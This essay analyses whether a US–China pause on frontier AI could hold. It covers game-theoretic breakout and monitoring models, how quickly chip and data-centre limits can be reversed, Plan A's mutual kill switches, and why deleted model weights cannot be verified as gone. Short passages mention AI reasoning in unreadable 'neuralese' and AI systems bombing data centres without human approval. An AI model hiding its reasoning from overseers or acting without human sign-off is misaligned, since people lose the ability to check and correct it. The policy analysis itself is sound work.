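Even with enough time to respond, governments might not pay for the inspections, and the inspections might not deter anyone. Gan therefore adds a game in which each country decides whether to comply or advance in secret. He gives survival a value of 1 and control over the outcome a value of 4, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. He chooses a probability of catastrophe for each outcome and sets the cost of developing AI at 0.8 and of pausing at 0.2.

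| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| The country advances and its rival does not respond | 20% | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| The country waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the other pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the other advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the 2.5 they would get if both paused.

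Monitoring gives the honest side a chance of finding out in time. Findings arrive at random at an average rate of m per month, so the chance of catching a breach within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). If the honest side catches the cheater in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Cheating then does not pay if

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

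The quantity ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. For a twelve-month window, inspectors need an average rate of 0.0319 findings a month, or one every 31 months. At that rate, they would have only a 32% chance of catching a breach in time. This is still enough to deter a breach, because a 32% chance of a payoff of 1.0 and a 68% chance of 3.2 average out at 2.5, the same as the country gets by complying.

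Monitoring must also be worth its cost to each country. Gan sets that cost at 27 × m for each side, where m is the number of findings a month, and each side gains 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing. Neither will therefore accept more than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring deters a breach only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or about 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length at month 18.9.

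Each country's payoff from the agreement, after paying for monitoring, falls from 1.638 at the start to 1.044 at month 18, when it is only slightly higher than the payoff from racing. By month 24 it would be 0.699, so both countries would rather race, even though enough monitoring could still deter a breach.

The last month in which the agreement still holds depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the delay before a restart. This table gives that month for a planned 36-month pause.

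| Cost of monitoring | No restart delay | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never | never | never |

The game's range ends at month 31.8, because after that the scheduled restart comes before a cheater could catch up. At the baseline cost, each month of delay in restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. A government that plans to answer a breach by restarting its own research would therefore want to keep staff and equipment ready.

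Faster growth in compute has a similar effect. If compute doubled every three months instead of every six, the agreement would hold only until month 10.9. Doubling the time AI development would take at full speed, from 18 months to 36, extends the agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

The two countries could also make cooperation worth more. Gan considers an agreement under which they do the same amount of safety research and verify it. In his simulation, this reduces the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game shortens the required window to 5.44 months, and the agreement then holds until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

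### Rivals that are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower's own research progresses only as fast as the leader's would if the leader had only 1.7% of its compute. The follower therefore depends on diffusion, which is why it takes a year to close a six-month gap.

Gan varied the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion, while keeping the follower six months behind and equally fast at the start of the pause. When the share is 61%, the initial catch-up time is 9.1 months and the agreement holds until month 8.0. At 41%, the catch-up time is 7.6 months and the agreement holds only until month 2.5. A follower with no diffusion, which needs only half the leader's compute, catches up in 6.0 months, so the agreement cannot start at all.

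If the follower has as much compute as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, and neither side would pay for that. If monitoring cost half as much, the window needed would fall to 3.45 months and the agreement could at least begin. Between close rivals, the quality and cost of inspections might therefore matter more than the terms of the pause.

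When the two countries also have equal capability, the follower's catch-up time is zero. A breach puts the cheater ahead immediately, so no amount of monitoring would catch it in time. Gan then uses a different endpoint, based on how large a lead the cheater needs for it to be decisive. If six months of full-speed work is enough, the agreement cannot begin. If the cheater needs nine months, the agreement lasts until month 5.7. It lasts until month 12.4 if the cheater needs twelve months, and until month 18.9, as in the main example, if it needs 15.5. If the cheater must complete the full 18 months of development, the agreement lasts until month 22.8. Choosing the required lead means deciding which capabilities count as dangerous, a question that using catch-up time had avoided.

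The leader might cheat as well, but Gan's main example keeps the time available to catch it at twelve months throughout the pause, although the leader's chips also accumulate. If that time shrinks too, and twelve months of full-speed progress would be decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating and is more tempted to break out, and the agreement ends at month 10.8.

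### Slower copying or slower chip growth

To give the leader more time, governments could try to slow diffusion, for example with better security around algorithms, or slow the growth of the follower's compute. In the simple version of the model, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months to the twelve-month catch-up time. But Gan finds that halving diffusion extends the initial catch-up time to 14.9 months, while halving the growth of research capacity extends it to 13.3. In his simulation of a leader that pauses alone, halving diffusion reduces the risk of catastrophe by 11 percentage points, compared with 5 for halving the growth of research capacity.

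That ranking holds only for a breach at the start of the pause. Slower diffusion reduces the follower's speed by a fixed amount, but slower compute growth reduces it by more each month. The next table includes Gan's baseline and his initial figures for the two halved cases. The other figures come from solving his equation with the same parameters, which also reproduces his published results.

| Change | Catch-up time at the start (months) | After 12 months of pause | After 24 months of pause |
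|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 | 10.3 | 6.5 |
| Compute doubles every year instead of every six months | 13.3 | 11.3 | 9.4 |
| Compute stops growing after 12 months | 12.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Compute stops growing at the start | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |

From about month 7 onwards, slower growth in compute gives the leader more time than slower diffusion does. If the payoffs stay the same, halving diffusion makes the agreement last until about month 23 instead of month 18.9. If compute doubled once a year, the catch-up time would still be about 7.7 months at month 36, so a three-year pause would end before the catch-up time fell to 6.89 months.

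If compute stops growing, the catch-up time stops falling. A follower that breaks the agreement in the second year starts with the same model, gap and research capacity as one that breaks it on the first day, so it needs the same 15.1 months. Freezing compute later fixes the catch-up time at a lower level, because the follower keeps the chips it has already added. If the freeze came after about month 23, the catch-up time would already be too short for the agreement in Gan's example.

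This result assumes that research capacity grows only through added chips. But researchers also find better methods, which a country could save up during a pause. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses a historical estimate that methods improve threefold a year. If that rate continued, and better methods helped research as much as an equivalent increase in compute, the follower's catch-up time would fall from about 12.5 months at the start of the pause to 7.1 months after two years, even with no new chips. Keeping this time from shrinking would therefore require limits on research as well as a freeze on chips.

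Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar objection to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China pause under mutual verification. In that plan, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could almost immediately apply the banned methods to a stock of chips that had been growing for years. Forethought warns that a single secret project could then reach superintelligence within a week. This estimate is much more extreme than any in Gan's model, which contains no stock of unused methods.

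A freeze on compute also has drawbacks that Gan's model cannot capture. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's writers, argues that growing compute is good while countries are cooperating, provided they prepare measures beforehand that would make it easier to limit chips if the deal broke down. Chips are used to serve customers and run safety research as well as to train new models. In Gan's model, safety research depends on the share of compute a country gives to it, not on the total, so a freeze would not reduce safety. If safety research benefits from more chips, the parties would have to weigh the research lost to a freeze against the extra months of warning.

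The same post calls a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more neglected risk than a covert project. Gan's game covers only secret breaches, but his catch-up time also applies to an open one. An open breach has no detection delay, so the catch-up time is only the time to restart.

### How much the date depends on chosen numbers

In every version of the follower that Gan tries, catch-up time falls while compute grows. The date of month 18.9 is much less certain. He says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the other payoffs are also illustrative. The AI Futures Project gave its figures, including 18 months of full-speed development and a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI would advance.

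If the chosen risks are replaced with those from Gan's own simulation, the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% for a completed 36-month pause and 80% for a race. Racing is then so dangerous that, early in the pause, the leader would rather wait than respond to a breach, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring cannot deter anyone. The threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, but the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. If the AI Futures Project's 75% is instead 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but cooperation is worth less and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

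The benefit of a long pause is also uncertain. In the simulation, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, but only if the first country to finish development also ends the danger from the other. If both countries complete their programmes, the chance is 79%.

The cost of monitoring is also a chosen number. Heinonen thought inspectors would need about three months to confirm a hidden violation at a declared Iranian site. If AI inspectors also took three months on average to find a breach, the detection rate would be one-third per month. At Gan's baseline of 27, monitoring at that rate would cost each country 9, six times what cooperation is worth to it. Either AI inspections would be much more expensive relative to the stakes than Iran's were, or 27 is too high.

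Monitoring just strong enough to make cheating no more attractive than complying also leaves a great deal of risk, since a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10% with a twelve-month window, inspectors would need to produce ln(10) / 12, or about 0.19, findings a month. That is six times the rate needed for deterrence and more than three times the highest rate either country would pay for. Even at that highest rate, a breach on the first day would succeed about half the time. A government that doubted its rival's calculations, or its own estimate of them, could reasonably find this risk unacceptable.

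The calculation also leaves out some of the problems that inspectors met in Iran. Gan assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas Heinonen and Brookings disagreed over whether the same inspection record showed a violation. He counts the money and effort that monitoring takes, but notes that he omits the security risk of letting a rival see inside one's facilities. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that this risk is a main reason why arms control is rare. Even when monitoring is affordable and strong enough, the game still has a stable outcome in which both countries race, so the model gives the conditions under which an agreement could hold but does not predict that governments would reach one.

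A more basic difficulty is that the follower can overtake the leader and still finish second. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes it after a year. But after the leader restarts, it still completes the 18 months of development first, at month 39.6, because a follower that is ahead has nothing left to copy and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. Gan concludes that a breakout is decisive in his example only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower can use it before either country finishes.

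The follower's weakness therefore gives the leader a year to respond and makes the leader likely to win anyway. A rival that does more of its own research would leave the leader less time and could keep its lead after overtaking. This makes the near-equal cases more worrying, although the paper focuses mostly on the main example.

### Shifting power and broken promises

Political scientists have studied a related problem in explaining why states go to war when both could do better by negotiating. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that negotiation can fail even when neither side is mistaken about the other. A state that is growing stronger would like to offer its currently stronger rival concessions in return for not attacking, but the rival cannot trust it to keep making them once the balance has shifted. If the shift is large and fast enough, the rival attacks while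 it still has the advantage.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the bargaining surplus, the amount left over after each side gets what it could secure alone. In his simplest case, two patient states dispute a territory, fighting destroys a fraction d of its value, and one state's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. The declining state fights if Δ × (1 − d) > d. If war destroys a fifth of the value, that state will fight to prevent a shift of more than 25 percentage points.

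Gan points out that a pause differs from his own model because the visible gap in capability stays the same while the capacity for a breakout grows. This makes the shift harder to see, and it may matter in much the way Powell describes. A follower with the leader's compute would need 4.4 months to cross the gap at the start of the pause and only 1.2 months after two years. A leader that expected the pause to collapse would therefore have a reason to start racing early, before its head start lost value.

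Gan's game does not allow for this. It gives an open race the same value whenever it begins and examines each review of the agreement separately. If both sides could foresee that the agreement would fail at month 18.9, the leader might leave sooner. After monitoring costs, each country is 0.638 better off than in a race at the start of the pause but only 0.044 better off at month 18, so by then a small expected loss of position would be enough to make the leader leave. The 18.9 months could therefore overstate how long the agreement would last. However, Gan notes that repeated renewals can support cooperation, because a country that cheats also gives up the benefits of later rounds.

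Powell also describes a way for peace to fail without any shift in power. A state that can deter an attack indefinitely may still prefer war if the total cost of deterrence over the years exceeds the expected cost of removing the threat. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that if the United States had to keep a permanent advantage over the Soviet Union, the expense might drive it to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

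Gan's agreement ends for a similar reason. At month 24, monitoring that would deter a breach costs each country 1.80, while cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. The monitoring cost in his model also rises as chips accumulate, so two governments could sign an agreement that benefits both, comply fully, and both be unwilling to continue it two years later.

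## How quickly limits on chips can be undone

In Gan's model, the time left to respond to a breach stops shrinking once both countries stop adding chips. This lasts only while the limit holds, and a country that leaves an agreement can start undoing the limit at once, for example by breaking the seals on its chips, fetching them from a warehouse or building new data centres to house replacements. The reversal time ranges from hours for a rule about what chips may do to several years for a chip factory that must be rebuilt.

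Published figures exist mainly for data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites two from Epoch AI. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site, which would draw about as much power as a large nuclear reactor supplies, should take twelve. The other reversal times in this table are rough estimates. They assume that the country breaks the limits openly, controls its own sites and has made no special preparations.

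| Limit | What undoing it involves | Reversal time |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on what chips may do | Starting a forbidden training run on the same machines | Hours to days |
| Chips under seal in their data centre | Breaking the seals, restarting the machines, replacing failed parts | One to four weeks |
| Chips in storage or at another site under joint watch | Seizing them, moving them and reinstalling them in halls that still stand | One to three months, or never if they are abroad |
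| Destroyed chips, factories still running | Making or buying replacements | Six to eleven months for the whole stock |
| Dismantled data centres | Rebuilding halls, power and cooling | Four to twelve months for one site, longer for a country's whole stock |
| Idle chip factories | Restarting the lines and waiting for the first chips | Six months to a year |
| Dismantled chip factories and lithography machines | Building both again | Three to five years or more |

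### From hours to years

An agreement might let chips serve customers but forbid companies to train new models on them. Nothing physical separates the permitted work from the forbidden work, so a company can switch as fast as its engineers can load a training job. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, recommends a milder rule for the United States, under which companies might have to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. A company that stopped following the rule could have five times as much compute for research within days. Inspectors could slow the switch a little by limiting the fast links between chips, which large training runs need more than serving customers does.

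Sealed chips stay in their racks, with power, cooling and staff nearby. Breaking a seal takes minutes, and most of the delay would come from restarting machines that have stood idle. Seals are therefore more useful for detecting a violation than for delaying one. Inspectors might take months to notice a forbidden training run on working chips, but they would notice almost at once if a seal were broken or a camera had stopped working, leaving nearly all of the reversal time for a response.

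Chips in a warehouse have to return to a building with power and cooling. If that building still stands, installation can be quick. Nvidia reported in 2024 that xAI's first Colossus cluster in Memphis began training 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. Seizing, transporting and testing the chips would add time, bringing the total to perhaps one to three months. If the agreement has moved the chips abroad, the country may have to fight for them and may never get them back.

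Reversal time adds to training time, so it matters more for shorter runs. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 100,000 H100s need about 28 hours for a run of 10^25 FLOP and 17 weeks for one of 10^27 FLOP. Sealing the chips would lengthen the smaller run to between eight days and a month, but would add only 6% to 24% to the larger one.

A country that destroys its chips can replace them with newly made ones. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, which means that factories produce as much computing power in the next six months as everyone has installed so far. At that pace, a country that destroyed all its chips and kept its share of new production would regain its original computing power in six months, and half of it in about three and a half. OpenAI's compute grows more slowly, at around 2.2 times a year according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due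 to increasing lead times*, and replacing it at that rate would take between ten and eleven months. Recovery takes one doubling time, so it is slowest where chip production has already slowed. It also takes longer for a country that imports its chips, because its suppliers can refuse to sell.

Finke's four months matches the 122 days that Nvidia gave for the whole Memphis site, where xAI put its chips into an existing factory building. Building from bare ground would probably take longer. A country would also struggle to rebuild all its data centres as fast as its fastest one, because the projects would compete for the same transformers, turbines and electricians. Epoch AI guesses that each tenfold increase in the scale of compute lengthens lead times by about a year. That guess is about growth to sizes nobody has yet built, and a country that had kept its old sites and grid connections would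 probably do better.

Builders already have strong reasons to hurry. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, estimates that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its total value. Major projects move fastest in the United States and the United Arab Emirates and slowest in Germany, so two countries that dismantled equal amounts would recover at different speeds. Those differences come partly from permits and queues for a grid connection, which a government in a hurry could waive.

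Chip factories take the longest to rebuild. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, broke ground on its first Arizona factory in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024. A country that had dismantled its factories would also need new lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type. If the factories were only idle, the first new chips might appear within six months to a year, since an advanced chip spends three or four months on the production line. Because few companies can design or make AI chips, Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, thinks the United States and China could easily take joint control of the supply (*Introducing Plan A*, 2026).

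### How Iran undid its limits

The JCPOA included several limits of these types. Iran had to store centrifuges and cut its uranium stock. It also had to remove the core vessel from its reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium, the other main bomb material, and fill the vessel with concrete. After the United States left the deal, Iran reversed some of these steps much faster than others.

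The quickest reversal came at Fordow, an underground plant where Iran could keep 1,044 centrifuges installed as long as they enriched no uranium. In November 2019, Iran resumed enrichment there within days of announcing that it would.

Rebuilding the uranium stock took months. The deal capped Iran's stock at 300 kg of uranium gas, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. Iran passed the cap in July 2019 and held about 1,020 kg of uranium by February 2020. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Iran's breakout time had by then fallen to 3.8 months, from about a year under the deal. Most of the centrifuges Iran had put in storage were still there. The institute remarked that a country with enrichment capacity can quickly rebuild a stockpile it has surrendered.

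By the enrichment formula, making a kilogram of 3.67% uranium from natural uranium, with tails at 0.4%, takes about 3.9 SWU, so the extra 820 kg took roughly 3,200 SWU. The 5,060 machines that the deal allowed can do that much work in seven and a half months, which is about how long Iran took. A bomb requires about 760 kg of this uranium as feed, and the same machines can enrich it to weapons grade with another 1,760 SWU, or about four months of work. Iran had given up the uranium but kept the machines to make more, so it could cut its breakout time by two-thirds just by keeping what they produced.

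Chip factories are to an AI agreement what centrifuges are to a nuclear one. If the parties destroy chips but leave the factories running, the factories will replace them, much as Iran's centrifuges could replace the uranium it shipped abroad. Cutting production has a longer-lasting effect, although a country with idle factories could restart them, as Iran could with its idle centrifuges at Fordow.

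The concrete at Arak lasted longer than the other measures. The reactor had not started when Israel bombed it in June 2025, nearly a decade after Iran filled the vessel. But Ali Akbar Salehi, then the head of Iran's atomic agency, said in 2019 that Iran had secretly bought spare tubes for the vessel before pouring the concrete. Iran continued with the redesigned reactor that the deal called for and never tested the spares. If he was telling the truth, the inspectors had watched Iran destroy a part it could replace. Destroying chips in front of inspectors has the same weakness unless the inspectors know how many chips there are.

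### Plan A's growing stock of chips

All of these limits assume that the parties want fewer chips, or at least no more of them. The AI Futures Project, whose proposals supplied Gan's main figures, recommends the opposite. Its scenario *AI 2040*, announced in Axios' *First look* (2026) on 9 July, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to a deal called Plan A, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

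The two governments first declare where their chips are and stop all training of new models. They move nearly all existing chips to licensed data centres that both sides audit, and inspectors in the factories make sure new chips go there too. Alexander thinks the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. After long negotiations, training resumes with open research, bans on dangerous methods and a ceiling on capability that rises at the same pace in both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

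Meanwhile, the number of chips keeps growing. Tom Davidson of Forethought quotes the project's figures, which imply that compute grows roughly fivefold each year from 2030 to 2033 and then more slowly until 2040. The authors would rather gain capability from more chips than from better methods, for safety reasons. With enough compute, a developer can run a very large model that writes out its reasoning in ordinary language, which people can read and check. Smaller models might reach the same level by reasoning in "neuralese", strings of numbers that people can't read. The authors also worry about secret projects, which can copy a new method but not a data centre.

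They are in a hurry because they expect the deal to fail eventually. Alexander compares it with the START agreements on nuclear weapons, which lasted a few decades, and the JCPOA, which he says barely lasted two years. If cooperation might last only a decade, the authors want the safety research done within it, with as much compute as possible.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Davidson thinks that Plan A could make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous, because a country could then turn all its new chips to starting an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of improvements that begins once AI systems can do AI research themselves. Plan A stops just short of that point. He compares the explosion to a fire halted at a city's gates, and the new chips to "dry tinder", buildings of flammable wood that the city puts up to study the fire.

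He calculates the effect from the project's own estimates that compute will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, an explosion would therefore be 25 times faster, and if it broke down in 2040, about 600 times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

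The most extreme of these figures are probably exaggerated. A commenter on the Forethought essay pointed out that some research has to happen in sequence. If an experiment takes a week to produce a result, more chips don't speed it up, and squeezing a year's progress into a day would mean finding a way around every such wait almost immediately. A collapse that leaves weeks instead of a year would still be serious. With so many chips ready to use, the delay that matters is the time needed to reverse the rule against dangerous research, which is a few days at most.

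How much this should count against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI is without it. Davidson says that if an intelligence explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up a hundredfold cannot make things much worse. But if the risk of extinction was 10%, and a shortage of chips would have prevented an intelligence explosion altogether, the extra chips could create the danger that the deal is meant to avoid.

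Kokotajlo acknowledges in the interview that, without a remedy, a race that resumed after the deal would run on ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. He and his co-authors propose making the growth reversible, so that a breakdown returns both countries to roughly the compute they had when they signed. According to the blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, co-author Thomas Larsen says that building more data centres is a good idea only if three conditions hold. Fast growth must bring large benefits, such as keeping declared projects ahead of secret ones, inspectors must be able to verify what data centres do, and the parties must be able to destroy the new compute reliably if the deal fails.

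### Switches in the rival's hands

Plan A gives each country two ways to disable the other's chips. The chips would work only while they received encrypted "continue" messages from the rival, which could stop sending them. The countries would also build their new data centres abroad, where the rival's forces could reach them more easily. China would build in Canada, and America in Mongolia.

The result has been called "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal ended, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres in Canada, and China would destroy its own machines before they could take them. The United States would do the same with its data centres in Mongolia. Kokotajlo's interview describes this as a way to destroy data centres without bloodshed, since an attack on the rival's own territory might start a world war.

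The destruction would have to be almost complete, because by 2040 the world would have about ten thousand times the compute it had in 2030. The table shows the effect of different surviving shares, using the project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute gives a fivefold speed-up. Like Davidson, it starts from an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030. It ignores the waiting times between experiments.

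| Share of 2040 compute that survives | Compute relative to 2030 | Length of the intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000× | 14 hours |
| 10% | 1,000× | 3 days |
| 1% | 100× | 2 weeks |
| 0.1% | 10× | 10 weeks |
| 0.01% | 1× | 1 year |

Destroying 99% of the compute in 2040 would only return the world to its 2033 level of compute. If 1% of the compute is hard to find, or if a handful of sites disable their own switches in time, most of the protection is lost.

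Davidson questions whether the parties could stop a cheater. An intelligence explosion might be over before anyone noticed it. A cheater could also copy its new model's weights and its research findings out of a data centre just before the rival destroyed it, and start the next race with a large lead. Kill switches cut the response time to almost nothing, but they do not help a government that has not yet noticed the breach.

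He also doubts that the switches would work. A country preparing to break the deal could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, interfere with the rival's forces and fly in troops to guard its data centres. Davidson suggests forbidding each country to keep any forces in or near the country that hosts its sites. A third power would create another difficulty. If Europe caught up and built some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China, the United States could no longer destroy all of Europe's compute alone and would have to trust China to destroy the rest.

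Davidson's greatest worry is that a government would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, a country refrains from attacking because its rival would strike back. Under Plan A, a country would similarly be discouraged from destroying its rival's data centres because it would lose its own. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the compute of both countries or keep its own chips and race. Destroying the chips would also require destroying the factories that could replace them and the robots that could build new factories. Davidson says that by then this would mean destroying most of the physical economy. He notes that Nvidia persuaded the US government to lift export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger pressure against destroying an economy.

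The chips each country held before the deal make the choice harder for China. Plan A lets countries keep compute equal to their pre-deal levels in "cold storage", out of the rival's reach. In 2040, the United States would have 35% of the world's working compute and China 20%, but their shares of the stored compute would be 80% and 8%. Destroying all compute outside storage would increase the American advantage from less than two to one to ten to one, so China would weaken its own position by enforcing the deal. Davidson also worries about the opposite case, in which neither country destroys anything. China would then enter the race with nearly as much compute as the United States and full knowledge of its published methods, which he thinks gives China a much better chance of winning than it has today. He does not consider this a decisive objection to the plan.

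He suggests that governments could eventually let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a breach, so that no one is tempted to hesitate. This might make the threat believable, but it would remove the last chance to catch a false alarm. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains why false alarms are likely. Radar can show whether a rival has launched nuclear missiles, and each side knows the other can see this. An intelligence explosion has no such signal, so governments would have to rely on experts who often disagree. Iran's inspection record caused long disputes even though inspectors could weigh the uranium.

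The same essay objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling ordinary disputes short of destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and shout at each other over a new Chinese training method until both agree to ban it. A government might also use the switch for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for example, could gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' compute if its economy came to depend less on chips than America's. A co-author of the scenario replied in the comments that even a loose arrangement of open research and mutual destruction would be much better than the present situation, and invited others to design better institutions.

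Dave Friedman, a newsletter writer, argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that exposed data centres might not deter anyone. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that survive an attack, he writes, whereas these data centres would be valuable and easy to seize. A government that feared losing them might use them first, or destroy its rival's after a false alarm. He also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations and overlooks their interests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses to the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a software developer who cannot imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there on the grounds that Canada is an easy target for the United States. Mowshowitz replies that this would not be an especially hard part of the plan if the money were good enough.

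Unlike most other ways of controlling chips, the switches would not let a government cut off its opponents and keep its own chips running. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, observes in Mowshowitz's collection that any one of two to five powers could shut down everyone's compute, including its own. Cold storage weakens this advantage somewhat, because a shutdown would leave the United States with most of the remaining chips.

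Governments would probably need the switches sooner than the scenario's 2040 date. Friedman reports that the authors' analysis gives the agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, or 18% over the first three years. Some of those failures would be partial, and the 48% figure must be very uncertain. But with odds anywhere near this, the parties should expect about an even chance of using the plan for destroying compute within ten years. The authors also think their plan is unlikely to happen, and the interview puts the chance of anything like it at 5% to 20%.

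### Holding back chips instead

The authors and Davidson both expect a deal to be fragile, but they draw opposite conclusions. The authors want to build compute and use it for safety research before the deal fails. Davidson would leave it unbuilt so that the failure does less damage. He proposes banning new data centres and chip factories, then letting capability rise slowly through better methods.

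Under his version, a country that abandoned the agreement would first have to build new data centres. If Finke's figures hold, each would take at least four months, or about a year at gigawatt scale, and other governments could watch the construction by satellite. Under Plan A, the country would already have the chips and could redirect them in days, and other governments would have to rely on monitoring the work inside its data centres. This difference is the strongest argument for limiting chips, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to bomb a data centre.

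Davidson mainly argues that restricting chips first keeps more options open. If the parties start by restricting chips and later find that they cannot make neuralese models safe, they can agree to build more chips, although this takes time. If they start by building chips and later find that they cannot detect cheating or destroy data centres quickly, they would have to tear down sites and factories that had become enormously valuable, and he expects them to refuse. Iran's negotiators, who had far less to lose, resisted destroying centrifuges for similar reasons.

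Restricting chips still gives up some of the safety benefit of large models with readable reasoning. It also makes better methods the main source of progress, and a secret project can steal a method. Davidson suggests tighter security and a preference for methods that work only at very large scale. Developers could also design chips and software for each other, so that a stolen method would run badly on other hardware. Nobody has shown that these measures would keep rivals from getting the methods, and Davidson is unsure which version is safer. His judgement depends on facts that nobody yet knows, including how quickly governments could detect a breach and whether they could eliminate secret projects.

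## Why deleting a model may not remove the capability

Limits on chips slow the training of new models but do much less about models that already exist. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a small cluster to run it, according to the MIRI paper *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026). Governments that want a longer breakout time may therefore have to delete some of their models as well.

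When Iran shipped enriched uranium abroad, it had to enrich more to replace it, but a developer that sends a model's weights abroad still has them. Inspectors can also keep accounts of uranium, because whatever goes into a plant has to come out as product or waste. The IAEA has lost track of Iran's most enriched uranium, but it knows how much it is looking for. Copying a file uses up no material, so similar accounts can't show how many copies of a model exist.

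### Copies that inspectors cannot count

Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. One reason is that the files are small. The best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Developers also make many copies during ordinary training, because they run many instances of a model on different machines and save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at successive stages.

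An agreement could require tamper-proof logs from the first day of a training run. Even then, someone might recover the weights from the hardware, for example from the signals a chip gives off while it works. Barnett notes that the developer could do this much more easily than an outsider. The logs would also start too late for models that already exist.

Engineers face the same problem on a smaller scale when they try to remove particular records from a model's training data. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that does this for language models with billions of weights and keeps evidence of each step. But deleting the records from one data store does not show that they are gone from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies.

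A government that deletes its best model therefore cannot prove it has done so, and a cautious rival will keep estimating its breakout time as though the model still existed. The deletion may lengthen the real breakout time, but the rival cannot count on the extra months when it decides what to give up in return.

### How the capability comes back

A party that wants a deleted model's abilities back can load a hidden copy or train an equivalent model from scratch. It can also get a weaker substitute by distilling a model from the deleted model's saved answers or by downloading an open-weight model. The reversal times in this table are rough estimates for a country that controls its own chips.

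| Route | What it needs | What it restores | Reversal time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden or stolen copy | A small cluster | The same model | Hours to days |
| Open-weight model | A download and a small cluster | A model some months behind | Hours to days |
| Distillation | Saved answers and a medium-sized cluster | Part of the model's ability | Weeks to months |
| Retraining | A large cluster, training data and the method | An equivalent model | One to six months, falling each year |

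A hidden copy is the fastest way to regain a deleted model's capability and the hardest to rule out. A one-terabyte model fits on 13 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, and MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 without monitoring. The strongest closed models may be larger, but Barnett thinks it very likely that a dangerous model could run on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch.

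A thief could also have a copy. If a rival's spies stole the weights before the owner deleted them, only the rival would still have the model.

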